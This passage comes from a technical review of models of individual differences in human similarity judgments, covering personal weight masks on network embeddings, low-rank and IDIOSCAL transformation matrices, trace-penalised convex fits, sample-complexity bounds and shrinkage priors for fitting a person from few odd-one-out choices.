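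Their network turns a photograph into 128 numbers $z_{if}$ and sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the embedding $x_{if}$. Each person a has a mask, a list of weights between 0 and 1 that multiplies the embedding:

$$\text{sim}_a(i,j) = \sum_f m_{af}^2\,x_{if}\,x_{jf}, \qquad m_{af} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\phi_{af})}$$

The fit adjusts φ, which can take any value, and the second formula keeps the mask within its range. A mask value of 0.5 leaves a dimension with a quarter of its full influence. Andrews and colleagues minimise

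$$-\sum_t \log P_a(\text{choice } t) + \alpha_1\sum_{i,f} x_{if} + \alpha_2\sum_{i,f}\max(0,-z_{if}) + \alpha_3\sum_{a,f}\phi_{af}^2$$

The first term rewards the model for giving each person's choices a high probability under that person's own mask. The term with $\alpha_1$ pushes entries towards zero, as in the method of Zheng and colleagues. The term with $\alpha_2$ discourages negative outputs, and the last term discourages extreme values of φ. $\alpha_1$ is 0.00005 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.01. $\alpha_3$ is either 0.00001 or 0.0001; the main text and the appendix give different values.

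A version without masks kept 22 of the 128 dimensions. People described these 22 in terms such as age, face width, balding and smiling. The smiling dimension appeared because some people didn't follow the instruction to ignore expression. A person's mask can account for this by having a value near zero on "smiling" if they followed the instruction and a higher value if they didn't.

Andrews and colleagues fitted the masks in two ways. In joint training, the network and the masks change together, so differences between people help to shape the shared dimensions, as in INDSCAL. If only some people attend to a feature, the network can give it large values while everyone else's masks reduce them. In the second method, the network is trained without masks and frozen before the masks are added. One person's mask then has no effect on anyone else's, so researchers can add a new person without refitting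 the others. The two versions predicted new choices to within one percentage point of each other.

A mask value can't exceed 1, so a mask added after training can only turn dimensions down. In the toy example, the person who sorts by kind needs an effective weight of 2 for "vehicle". The closest a mask can come is 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "red", which gives the tomato a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.74. The mask gets the most likely choice right but makes the person look less decisive. Joint training can avoid this because the network can learn larger values for every face, which the masks then scale down.

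The penalty on φ also pulls it towards zero, where the mask value is 0.5, so a person without any data would end up with a quarter of the unmasked similarity for every pair. This leaves the order of the pairs unchanged but makes all choices look more random. In the toy example, the probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 become 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. The pull is weak with such small values of $\alpha_3$, but it moves the probabilities away from the pooled model's.

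A penalty can instead pull a person's weights towards 1. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen copy of DreamSim, which represents each image by 1,792 numbers. The data came from eight people who had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. Each person had also seen about 9,000 other photographs in a brain scanner. These were far too many to arrange, so Chong and colleagues wanted to estimate how that person would judge them.

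Each person has 1,792 weights. The personal similarity of two images is the cosine of their reweighted embeddings, and the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)}\big[z(S_{ij}) - z(S_{ij}^{\text{obs}})\big]^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{1792}\sum_f (w_f - 1)^2$$

$S_{ij}$ is the model's similarity, and $S_{ij}^{\text{obs}}$ is the person's, taken from the distances in the circle. N is the number of pairs, and z rescales each set of similarities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This makes the first term equal to 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two sets. The fit therefore maximises the correlation minus a penalty for moving the weights away from 1.

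Chong and colleagues set λ to 1, which lets the weights change a fair amount. Moving every weight up or down by 0.3 adds 0.09 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile if it raises the correlation by more than 0.045. Doubling a single weight is worthwhile even if it raises the correlation by only 0.0003. Each fit used the 3,160 pairs formed by 80 of the photographs. For all eight people, the reweighted model matched their arrangement of the other 20 better than the original model did.

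The weights in this model can be negative, but their signs don't matter because only their squares affect the cosine. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the cosine either. The weights therefore describe only the relative importance of the dimensions, not how consistent the person is. To predict the probability of an odd-one-out choice, researchers would have to add a separately estimated multiplier and check whether weights fitted to arrangements apply to that task at all.

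As with other network embeddings, the colour differences a person cares about need not be confined to a few of DreamSim's 1,792 dimensions. With so many dimensions, some may happen to vary with colour more than others, and the weights can use that. But the weights cannot stretch the space in a direction between the axes.

### What weights cannot express

Weights can't add a distinction that the shared space lacks, as with the tomato and the strawberry that had the same embedding. When the difference is present but tiny, a mask whose values can't exceed 1 can't enlarge it. A very large weight can, but it also enlarges any errors the network makes on that dimension.

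Each weight also applies to every kind of object. Someone might care a great deal about colour when choosing clothes and hardly at all when comparing animals, but the model has only one weight for colour. The fitted weight is a compromise that depends on how many clothes and how many animals were in the triplets. Peterson and colleagues found that weights fitted to averaged ratings of fruit did not carry over to animals, which suggests that this may matter in practice.

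Weights also cannot combine dimensions. Suppose a shared space has separate dimensions for "red" and "orange", with a tomato at (1,0) and a carrot at (0,1). Someone who sorts by warm and cool colours would group the tomato with the carrot. But the weighted similarity of the two is $w_1^2 \times 1 \times 0 + w_2^2 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$ whatever the weights, because neither dimension is present in both. The person needs a new dimension, "warm", made by adding "red" and "orange". A personal transformation matrix can create it, because it can mix dimensions as well as stretch them.

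Even a matrix cannot fit some combinations of judgments. A collector of red vehicles might find a fire engine very similar to a red sports car but not much like a tomato or a white van. In the toy space, the sports car is (1,1), the sum of the tomato and the van, so its similarity to the fire engine is the sum of theirs for any weights or matrix. Schultz and Joachims gave a similar example, with two groups of points that no weighting could separate, and solved it by first applying a nonlinear function to the data. The same step did not improve results on the web pages.

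In the size-weight illusion, a large box feels lighter than a small one of the same weight, so people combine size and weight when they judge heaviness. If the illusion is stronger in some people than in others, they differ in how much size affects their judgment, and rescaling size and weight separately for each person doesn't capture that. Dunn and Harshman (1982), in *A Multidimensional Scaling Model for the Size-Weight Illusion*, note that the INDSCAL model allows far fewer kinds of individual difference than more general models do. Researchers had still been reluctant to use the general models because different transformations could fit the same data equally well, making the results hard to interpret.

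## Linear and low-rank transformations for one person

A personal transformation is a matrix A that multiplies every embedding before the model takes dot products:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = (Ax_i)^\top(Ax_j) = x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_f\sum_g M_{fg}\,x_{if}\,x_{jg}, \qquad M = A^\top A$$

The entry $M_{fg}$ weights the product of one item's value on dimension f and the other item's value on dimension g. The diagonal entries, where f = g, are the effective weights of the reweighting model. If all other entries are zero, the formula reduces to $\sum_f w_f^2\,x_{if}\,x_{jf}$, so reweighting is the special case in which M is diagonal.

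The off-diagonal entries let a person group things that share no dimension, such as the tomato at (1,0) and the carrot at (0,1) in the space with "red" and "orange". A cucumber is neither, so it is (0,0). Someone who sorts by warm and cool colours judges by the sum of the two numbers, which is 1 for the tomato and the carrot and 0 for the cucumber. Every diagonal M gives all three pairs a similarity of 0, so the choice rule gives each item a one-in-three chance of being the odd one out. This person needs the matrix

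$$M = vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1,1)$$

Similarity is now the product of the two items' sums. It is 1 between the tomato and the carrot, and 0 between the cucumber and either of them. The cucumber's chance of being the odd one out rises to 0.58, and tripling M raises it to 0.91.

A matrix can also undo a rotation of the shared space, which matters for raw network embeddings. Weights on the rotated toy space could not represent the person who sorts by kind, with effective weights of 2 for "vehicle" and 0.5 for "red". This matrix represents that person exactly:

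$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

In the rotated space, it gives the fire engine and the van a similarity of 2 and the fire engine and the tomato a similarity of 0.5, just as the weights did in the original space.

Every M likewise combines a set of axes with a weight on each. The axes are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the shared space, and the weights are its eigenvalues, which are never negative. The last matrix has the original "vehicle" and "red" directions as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) uses such a matrix to model one shopper's preferences, assuming that the shopper prefers whichever item is closer to an imagined ideal. In the paper's example, someone may want one material in a $50 shoe and a different one in a $200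 shoe. The eigenvectors describe combinations such as price with material, and the eigenvalues measure how much each combination matters to that shopper.

Because $M$ has the form $A^\top A$, the off-diagonal entry $M_{fg}$ can never exceed the average of $M_{ff}$ and $M_{gg}$. The model therefore can't describe someone who matches red things with orange things more readily than red with red and orange with orange. Such a person might be looking for contrasts within a palette, which is not really judging similarity in the usual sense.

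### Low-rank matrices

This flexibility requires fitting many values. In a space with p dimensions, a full symmetric M has p(p+1)/2 separate entries. If A has only r rows, M has rank at most r, so it acts along at most r directions, and the fit needs only rp numbers.

| Personal model | Fitted numbers | With 66 dimensions | With 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | p | 66 | 768 |
| Rank 1 | p | 66 | 768 |
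| Rank 5 | 5p | 330 | 3,840 |
| Full symmetric M | p(p+1)/2 | 2,211 | 295,296 |

The average THINGS contributor made only a few hundred choices, far too few to fit a full matrix in 768 dimensions. A rank-1 matrix has no more parameters than a set of weights with one per dimension, but it projects the embeddings onto a single new direction and discards everything else, whereas weights keep all the axes and change their lengths.

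If A has r rows, it projects each embedding onto r personal directions. The drawback is that this can discard differences that matter to the person. In the warm-and-cool example, which uses one direction, the tomato and the carrot both map to 1, so the model can't tell them apart. Given a tomato, a strawberry and a carrot, it rates all three pairs as equally similar, although the person may well judge the two red things to be the most similar pair.

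A low-rank correction avoids this by adding the personal directions to a shared matrix $M_0$, such as that of the pooled model:

$$M = M_0 + B^\top B$$

B has r rows of p numbers. If B is zero, the person's predictions are the pooled ones. Suppose $M_0$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the shared similarities as they are, and B has the single row (1,1). The tomato's similarity is then 2 to the strawberry, 1 to the carrot and 0 to the cucumber. This person groups warm-coloured items together but still treats the two red ones as the most similar.

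Adding $B^\top B$ can only stretch the space, so it doesn't suit someone who ignores a feature that most people use. For that, the correction has to change the shared transformation $A_0$ itself:

$$A = (I + UV^\top)A_0$$

U and V each have r columns. In the toy space with "vehicle" and "red", U = (0,−1) and V = (0,1) remove "red" and leave "vehicle" unchanged. In a space with p dimensions, U and V together contain 2rp numbers, which is 7,680 for r = 5 and p = 768.

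### What the choices determine

Choices depend on A only through M, so different versions of A can fit equally well. If Q is a rotation, then $Q^\top Q = I$ and

$$(QA)^\top(QA) = A^\top Q^\top Q A = A^\top A$$

The person who sorts the toy objects by kind illustrates this. Both of the following matrices produce effective weights of 2 for "vehicle" and 0.5 for "red":

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.41 & 0\\ 0 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ -1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

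The rows of $A_1$ suggest a strong interest in vehicles and a weak one in redness. The rows of $A_2$ suggest an interest in red vehicles and another in red things that aren't vehicles. No amount of data could distinguish between them, because the two matrices give the same probability for every possible choice. Any meaning a researcher sees in the rows of a fitted $A$ probably comes from the random numbers used to start the fit.

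Flipping the sign of a row of A doesn't change M either. The direction (1,1) gives the same M as (−1,−1), although (1,−1) gives a different one, in which red and orange oppose each other. The lost sign would matter for modelling what people like. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, fits personal models to ratings as well as to similarity judgments. In ratings of artworks, the sign shows whether someone prefers abstract or figurative works. But someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it may both keep two abstract paintings together in an odd-one-out choice.

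M itself and its eigenvectors are the same for $A_1$ and $A_2$, which makes them safer to interpret. But Xu and Davenport warn that eigenvectors are hard to tell apart when their eigenvalues are close. Consider two nearly identical matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.05 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The main direction of the first matrix is "vehicle", and the main direction of the second is an equal mix of "vehicle" and "red". A few accidental clicks could change one matrix into the other while barely affecting the predictions. A person's main direction is therefore worth naming only if its eigenvalue is well above the others.

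Whether a person's answers can determine the scale of M depends on how the model handles errors. *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries* (2024) assumes that people answer without errors, so multiplying M by any positive number leaves all the answers the same. Under the choice rule, inconsistent answers help determine the scale, as they did for weights. But if some M predicts all of a person's answers correctly, the fit keeps improving as that M is scaled up, and only a penalty limits its size.

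The items also limit what can be learned. Suppose the warm-and-cool sorter sees only tomatoes, strawberries and carrots. Adding any multiple of $vv^\top$ to M changes all three similarities by the same amount, because every item has a sum of 1. The probabilities stay the same, so the choices contain no evidence about whether this person cares about warmth. Adding a cucumber to the set would help more than collecting another hundred choices among warm-coloured foods.

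### A convex fit and the trace penalty

Although M has more entries than a low-rank A, the search for the best M is better behaved. If the person keeps i and j together, the log-loss for that choice is

$$-\log P = -x_i^\top M x_j + \log\sum_{(a,b)}\exp(x_a^\top M x_b)$$

The sum covers the three pairs in the triplet. Each similarity is linear in M, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear terms is convex, so the loss is convex in M. The allowed matrices, those of the form $A^\top A$, also make up a convex set, so the search over M is convex, as Schultz and Joachims' search for weights was. The same holds for a rule based on squared distances, which are also linear in M. Cosine similarity does not generally give a convex search, because it divides by lengths that depend on M.

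The loss is not convex in A. A and −A have the same loss because they give the same M. If the loss were convex, their average, the zero matrix, could not have a higher loss than they do. But the zero matrix predicts every choice at chance, so its loss is higher whenever A does better than chance. The gradient also vanishes at zero, as it did for personal weights, so a gradient-based search that starts there never moves.

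A limit on the rank spoils convexity even for M. The matrices that keep only "vehicle" and only "red" both have rank 1, but their average keeps both dimensions and has rank 2. The usual replacement is a penalty on the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of M:

$$\min_M\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(\text{choice } t) + \lambda\,\text{tr}(M)$$

The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the penalty grows by λ for each unit of stretch in any direction. A direction stays at exactly zero unless stretching along it would reduce the average loss by more than λ per unit. Zheng and colleagues' penalty on positive entries removes unneeded dimensions in the same way, but only along the given axes.

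In the example of the tomato, the carrot and the cucumber, M needs a trace of at least 2s to give the tomato and the carrot a similarity of s. The matrix with the smallest trace is $s\,vv^\top$, which has rank 1. If the person always rejects the cucumber and λ is 0.1, the best s is 2.08, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.8. If λ is one-third or more, the best M is zero and the model predicts at chance, however often the person gives the same answer.

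The trace of M also equals the sum of the squared entries of A, so the squared penalty that *Human alignment of neural network representations* puts on the transformation it fits to pooled judgments is equivalent to a trace penalty on M. Xu and Davenport instead penalise the squared entries of M. This shrinks large eigenvalues most and small ones very little, so it limits the size of M's entries without pushing M towards low rank.

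The trace penalty pulls a person's predicted similarities towards zero for every pair, and so pulls their predicted choices towards random. Someone who gave only a handful of answers would get worse predictions than those from the pooled model. Penalising $B^\top B$ in a low-rank correction instead pulls the person's similarities towards those given by $M_0$.

### IDIOSCAL and the models between

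Carroll and Chang proposed a separate matrix for each person in 1972, two years after their paper on INDSCAL. They named the model IDIOSCAL, for individual differences in orientation scaling, because the axes can point in different directions for different people. In *Multidimensional Scaling* (1980), Carroll and Arabie present it as the most general of a family of models that all contain INDSCAL as a special case.

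| Model | Person's matrix M | Personal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| INDSCAL | diagonal | p |
| PARAFAC2 | $DRD$, with D diagonal and R the same for everyone | p |
| Three-mode scaling | weighted sum of a few shared matrices | one per shared matrix |
| IDIOSCAL | any matrix of the form $A^\top A$ | p(p+1)/2 |

In PARAFAC2, R holds the cosines of the angles between the dimensions. If "red" and "orange" have a cosine of 0.5, the tomato and the carrot get a similarity of half the product of the person's two weights. Dimensions can therefore overlap without extra numbers for each person. But the overlap is the same for everyone, so PARAFAC2 can't represent both a person who treats red and orange as related and another who treats them as separate.

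Three-mode scaling, which Ledyard Tucker introduced in 1972, can represent both grouping by warmth and grouping by exact hue. Each grouping might have its own shared matrix, and each person would have a weight for each matrix. This takes fewer numbers per person than fitting everyone a separate matrix, but it assumes that a few patterns cover everybody, so a person who mixes the dimensions unusually gets the nearest available combination of the shared matrices.

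Higashi takes a similar approach with a neural network. Each item has an embedding of 8 numbers, and a small network turns 4 numbers per person into the 64 entries of that person's matrix. A separate network estimates those 4 numbers from some of the person's judgments. Training starts with matrices close to the identity, so everyone begins with nearly the same similarities. For judgments of faces, these matrices predicted little or no better than positive weights.

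The general models lack INDSCAL's main attraction, its fixed axes. Carroll and Arabie report proofs that INDSCAL determines its dimensions except for their order and signs. IDIOSCAL and three-mode scaling lack this property, and for PARAFAC2 it was still a conjecture in 1980. IDIOSCAL's axes are not fixed because multiplying every item's embedding by an invertible matrix $T$ and replacing each person's $M$ with $(T^{-1})^\top M\,T^{-1}$ leaves every similarity unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish one space and its personal matrices from a sheared version of that space with different matrices.

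A fit to a frozen network doesn't have this problem, because the embeddings are fixed and T has to be the identity. The problem returns if researchers train the shared space and the personal matrices together, as Andrews and colleagues did with masks. Researchers would then have to compare people by their predicted similarities, because the entries of the matrices depend on an arbitrary choice of space.

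### How many comparisons a low-rank matrix needs

Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, studied how the required number of judgments depends on rank. They assume m items with known embeddings of p numbers and a true matrix of rank r. Someone answers n randomly drawn questions of the form "is i closer to j or to k?", with errors, and the model uses squared distances. If the items spread evenly in all directions and the fit limits the trace, then with high probability

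$$R(\hat M) - R(M^*) = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{r\,p\,(\log p + \log^2 m)}{n}}\right)$$

R is the expected loss on a random comparison, $\hat M$ is the fitted matrix and $M^*$ is the best matrix within the limit. Ignoring logarithms, n must grow in proportion to rp, the number of values in a rank-r factor. Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons. Jain, Mason and Nowak also proved a lower bound showing that no method can improve on their general bound in the worst case, up to logarithms.

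The formula is useful for comparing designs. A rank-5 matrix needs about five times as many comparisons as a rank-1 matrix in the same space, and a 768-dimensional space needs about twelve times as many as a 66-dimensional one. But the formula is not useful for choosing the length of an experiment, because with the constants from the full theorem, 66 dimensions and rank 5 would take hundreds of millions of comparisons to guarantee a gap of 0.1 in the log-loss.

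Simulations by Jain and colleagues support these proportions. They generated 200 random items and counted the comparisons needed to bring the expected loss within 10% of the true matrix's loss. The count grew roughly linearly as they raised the rank from 1 to 10 in 100 dimensions, and again as they raised the number of dimensions from 10 to 100 at rank 10. Limiting the matrix's trace also gave better predictions than fitting a matrix without a limit.

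In the theory's worst case, a person who uses only a few of the original dimensions is not meaningfully easier to fit than one who mixes them all. In the simulations, a penalty that favours using few dimensions did somewhat better when the true matrix used few, and the trace limit did better otherwise. It is plausible that a person ignores most dimensions when they can be named, but the trace limit is the more sensible default for a raw network embedding, whose individual numbers mean little.

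Learning a full-rank matrix requires many more triplet answers than learning a low-rank one. *Dictionary Learning* (2025) proves that it can take at least p(p+1)/2 − 1 answers in p dimensions, which is one for each separate entry, minus one for the overall scale. For 768 dimensions, that is 295,295.

These results are only a guide to one person's odd-one-out choices, because the comparisons are not all independent and the embeddings of real photographs don't spread evenly in all directions. An average THINGS contributor's 380 choices provide 760 comparisons, but the two from the same triplet depend on each other. The guarantee of Jain and colleagues covers only new triplets of the same items. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends it to new items drawn from the same source, and to models that apply a fixed nonlinear function before the matrix, the kind the collector of red vehicles would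 need.

A fitted matrix can predict comparisons well and still be far from the true one. When the comparisons are between distances, adding the same amount to every squared distance between two items changes none of them, so the comparisons alone don't determine the distances. Jain and colleagues show that low rank removes this ambiguity if there are enough items, because at most r + 1 points can all be equally far apart in r dimensions. Their guarantee for the matrix also requires the right choice rule and items that vary in every direction of the shared space, and it weakens as the variation along any direction shrinks.

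## Fitting a person from few choices

An odd-one-out choice among three items gives at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information about a person, so 100 choices give at most 158 bits. For a 66-dimensional space, that is 2.4 bits per weight, enough to place each weight on a scale with about five steps. With 768 weights, it is only 0.2 bits per weight, and finding out whether each is high or low would take at least 485 choices.

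Real choices give less information than this because people aren't fully consistent. Suppose half of a population has effective weights of 2 for "vehicle" and 0.5 for "red", and the other half has the reverse. A new person from this population picks the odd one out from the fire engine, the tomato and the van. If we don't know which half the person belongs to, the tomato and the van each have a 0.45 chance of being picked, and the uncertainty about the answer is 1.368 bits. If we did know, 1.085 bits of uncertainty would remain, because people in both halves sometimes give each of the three answers. The answer therefore gives us, on average, only the difference of about 0.28 bits of information about which half the person belongs to.

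Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues prove the earlier guarantee for shared spaces in *Supplementary for "VICE"* by counting all the embeddings that a fit could return. The same argument works for personal weights in a fixed space, with the number of weights replacing the number of entries in the embeddings. With the same settings as before, the bound requires about 670 choices for four weights, 5,700 for 66 and 62,000 for 768. It is cautious because it has to hold for every set of weights, including sets that no real person would have. A fit from few choices also needs information about which weights are plausible, most of which comes from other people.

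### Shrinkage as a prior

Shrinkage starts from the assumption that a person probably resembles the pooled model. Suppose that people's effective weights on dimension f follow a normal distribution around the pooled value $\bar a_f$, with a standard deviation of τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given a person's choices is proportional to the probability of the choices given the weights, times the prior probability of the weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum:

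$$-\log P(a \mid \text{choices}) = -\sum_t \log P(\text{choice } t \mid a) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_f (a_f - \bar a_f)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The most probable weights therefore minimise the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the pooled weights. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda = 1/(2\tau^2)$, so a strong penalty means assuming that people differ little. The penalty that pulls the personalised DreamSim's weights towards 1 has the same form. If a program averages the loss over n choices instead of summing it, it must also divide the penalty by n. Otherwise the prior has as much influence with a thousand choices as with ten.

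This example fits a single personal number, b. A person's effective weights are 1 + b for "vehicle" and 1 − b for "red", so b = 0 gives the pooled model, and b has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. One person sees many triplets of a fire engine, a tomato and a white van, and rejects the tomato 74% of the time, the van 14% and the fire engine 12%. If these proportions stay constant, the fit changes with the number of answers as follows.

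| Choices | b | Weight of "vehicle" | Weight of "red" | Probability that the tomato is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| any number, no penalty | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The fit covers half the distance to the person's own value after about six choices, but every triplet in this example sets colour against kind. If only one triplet in twenty did so, the same progress would take about 125 choices. In a space with 66 dimensions, a person's weight on "food" may therefore move towards their own value early on, while their weight on "sports equipment" stays close to the pooled value for the whole session. The penalty does this automatically, because it keeps a weight near the pooled value unless the person's choices have tested that dimension.

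If τ is too small, everyone gets the pooled model, and if it is too large, a few accidental clicks can distort the weights. One person's choices usually aren't enough to set τ, but researchers can try several values on many other people and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the fits.

The shape of the prior also matters. Zheng and colleagues' penalty on positive entries corresponds to an exponential prior, which makes larger entries less likely. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, on the two most important dimensions this method had produced for the THINGS objects, most objects had values very close to zero and the rest were spread over a wide range. An exponential prior doesn't match that pattern, and overcoming the prior takes a lot of data. VICE instead uses a prior with a narrow peak at zero and a broad spread of larger values, which probably helps explain why it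 needs fewer choices. A normal prior on personal weights could have a similar weakness. If most people are close to the pooled model on nearly all dimensions but far from it on one or two, the penalty pulls hardest on the weights that make a person distinctive.

Shrinking weights also has an advantage over shrinking the similarities themselves, because personal weights change the predictions for every pair that involves the reweighted dimensions, including pairs the person has not seen. Higashi tested shrinking similarities on 1,682 people who had each arranged 20 of 96 faces, placing faces with similar personalities close together. He blended each person's own distances with other people's average distances, and chose the proportions on the people used for training. This simple method did better than any other he tried on pairs the person had already arranged. On other pairs it was no better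 than the average, because there were no personal distances to blend in.

### Fitting fewer numbers

Another remedy is to personalise a few dimensions and leave the rest at their pooled values. This is an extreme form of shrinkage, with τ at zero for most dimensions. The natural choice is the dimensions, or combinations of them, on which other people differ most. In some domains, one number per person may capture much of the variation between people. When Higashi fitted separate weights to 553 people's ratings of artworks, a single direction accounted for 64% of the variance in weights between people, and it closely tracked their preference for abstract or figurative art. For 175 people who rated photographs, the leading direction accounted for only 40%. These ratings measured how much people liked the images, so the shares for similarity judgments may differ.

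A fit can also assign a person to a group and use the group's weights. This takes very little information about the person. In the population with two halves, a person who rejects the tomato is 4.5 times as likely to sort by kind as by colour. A second such answer, on a triplet with different objects, raises the odds to 20 to 1. The group's weights can come from thousands of choices by its members.

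PsiZ, a software package for building embeddings from similarity judgments, can fit one set of attention weights per group in this way. Mah, Tanaka and Roads (2024) used it to compare experts with novices in *The influence of expertise and individual differences on psychological embeddings*. They showed faces of players from four NBA basketball teams to two basketball experts, 12 fans and 16 people unfamiliar with the sport. The experts' embeddings were consistent with grouping the faces by team, while those of the fans and novices were consistent with grouping by facial features. In a second experiment, 13 native Japanese speakers and 24 non-speakers judged kanji characters from four categories of meaning. The non-speakers relied on appearance, and the speakers' judgments were consistent with both appearance and meaning. In both experiments, the embeddings agreed with the strategies people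 reported.

Two experts are too few to show how experts judge in general. But the fans knew the players and still judged like novices, so a system that had grouped them with the experts because they follow basketball would have given them the wrong weights.

Such mistakes can make predictions worse. Among 150 of the people who had arranged faces, Higashi predicted each person's arrangements from the personal numbers of each of the others. On average, this did worse than ignoring individual differences, and it helped only when the two people's numbers were close. Questionnaires don't reliably identify the right group either. In the odd-one-out data of Andrews and colleagues, the personal numbers hardly predicted a person's gender, age or region of ancestry.

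People may also not fall into groups. The weights of the 553 people who rated artworks spread continuously around a single peak, rather than dividing into lovers of abstract and lovers of figurative art. A group model would assign people near the middle to one group or the other more or less by chance. A number on a continuous scale describes them better and requires only slightly more information.

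### Learning how people differ

A prior with a single τ treats all departures from the pooled model the same way, but people may differ in regular patterns. For example, those who pay attention to the age of a face might tend to ignore its width. A model trained on many people can learn such patterns, and a new person's choices are then needed only to locate that person within them. Higashi's model from the previous section does this with four numbers per person.

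For small sets of items, training directly adjusts the eight numbers in each item's embedding. Andrews and colleagues' main set has 4,921 faces, too many to fit this way from the available choices. For this set, Higashi takes features from a CLIP network, reduces them to the 32 directions along which the faces vary most, and learns a matrix that converts these 32 numbers into eight. This version can also embed a new photograph.

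A network called the encoder then turns a person's judgments into that person's four numbers, z. It processes each judgment separately, together with the embeddings of the items, and gives the result a score. It then averages the results, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and converts the average into z. Because the encoder uses an average, the order of the judgments doesn't affect z, and the same encoder can handle ten judgments or two hundred.

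A second network, the decoder, turns z into a personal model. Higashi compares four levels, each allowing people to differ in more ways than the last.

| Level | What the decoder produces from z | Personal values for triplets of 100 faces |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | nothing, so everyone gets the same prediction | 0 |
| D1 | one positive weight per dimension | 8 |
| D2 | a matrix that multiplies every embedding | 64 |
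| D3 | the same matrix and a separate shift for each face | 864 |

At D1, the weights are

$$w(z) = w_0 \odot \log\big(1 + e^{h(z)}\big)$$

Here $w_0$ is the set of weights everyone shares, h(z) is the output of a small network, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The logarithm is always positive, so a person can weight a dimension more or less heavily but can't reverse it. The multiplier is 1 for everyone at the start of training, so D1 starts out the same as a model without individual differences.

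For ratings, D2 produces eight weights that may be negative, so it can describe someone who prefers abstract art when most people prefer figurative art. For triplets, it produces an 8×8 matrix A(z) that multiplies each item's embedding. The model then computes the three pairwise similarities and turns them into probabilities with the usual choice rule. If the similarity is a dot product, reversing a direction changes nothing, as the previous section explained, so D2 can only add the mixing of dimensions. Evidence that D2 helps with artwork ratings therefore doesn't show that odd-one-out choices need a matrix.

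D3 can also describe reactions to single items. If one face reminds someone of a cousin, shifting that face's embedding can move it closer to other faces that look like family members. But such shifts do not help with faces outside the training set, and in Higashi's tests they did not improve predictions for new faces.

All these values depend on only four numbers, so a person at D2 can't have just any 8×8 matrix. As in three-mode scaling, someone with unusual judgments gets the nearest match in the range the model learned from other people.

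In each round of training, the program randomly splits every person's judgments in two. For triplets and ratings, the first part contains 5% to 55% of them. The encoder computes z from the first part, and the loss measures how well the decoder predicts the second. The encoder therefore learns to extract what carries over to a person's other judgments. Higashi first tried an encoder that produced a probability distribution over z, but it gave everyone the same z, which the decoder ignored. The final version produces a single z for each person, with a small penalty on its squared entries. This penalty amounts to a normal prior on z's four entries, by the argument above.

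For a new person, the encoder produces z in one step without further training. Higashi compared this with freezing the decoder and searching for the z that best fits the person's judgments. The two methods did equally well once there were about 20 to 50 judgments, and the encoder did better with fewer. This is probably because a search can overfit to noise in a handful of judgments, whereas the encoder has learned from other people's judgments how much to infer from so few.

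Fitting more numbers per person did not always help. In the face arrangements, D1 worked best with two to four numbers per person and tended to overfit with eight, even though 1,682 people had taken part. In joke ratings from 11,067 people, a simple regression on other people's ratings captured more of the individual differences than the model did, even when Higashi enlarged it.

The success of D1 also depends on learning its dimensions together with the weights, as INDSCAL does, so that it can create dimensions that suit the ways people differ. If many people in the training data grouped red with orange, D1 could learn a "warm" dimension and then represent those people with weights alone. Higashi found something similar for artworks, where D1 partly reversed the preference for abstract art by representing it on several dimensions with opposite signs. The dimensions of a frozen network embedding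 can't adapt this way, so good results for D1 don't show that weights alone would be enough there.

### What sharing saves in theory

Sharing part of a model reduces the number of answers that each person has to give. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, work out by how much for preferences. They extend Xu and Davenport's model of a single shopper to many users. Each user k has a separate ideal point $u_k$, but everyone shares the matrix M that defines distance. The difference between the squared distances of items i and j from the ideal point is

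$$\delta_{ij}^{(k)} = x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j + v_k^\top(x_i - x_j), \qquad v_k = -2Mu_k$$

Defining $v_k$ makes the formula linear in all the unknowns. With d dimensions, M has d(d+1)/2 separate entries and each $v_k$ has d. If users could report these differences exactly, K users together would need at least d(d+1)/2 + dK comparisons, which per user is

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2K}$$

For 66 dimensions, a single user would have to make 2,277 comparisons, while 100 users would have to make about 88 each and 1,000 users about 68 each. Canal and colleagues show that some choice of comparisons achieves this minimum. They also give an example in which the total is high enough but the comparisons overlap too much to determine the answer.

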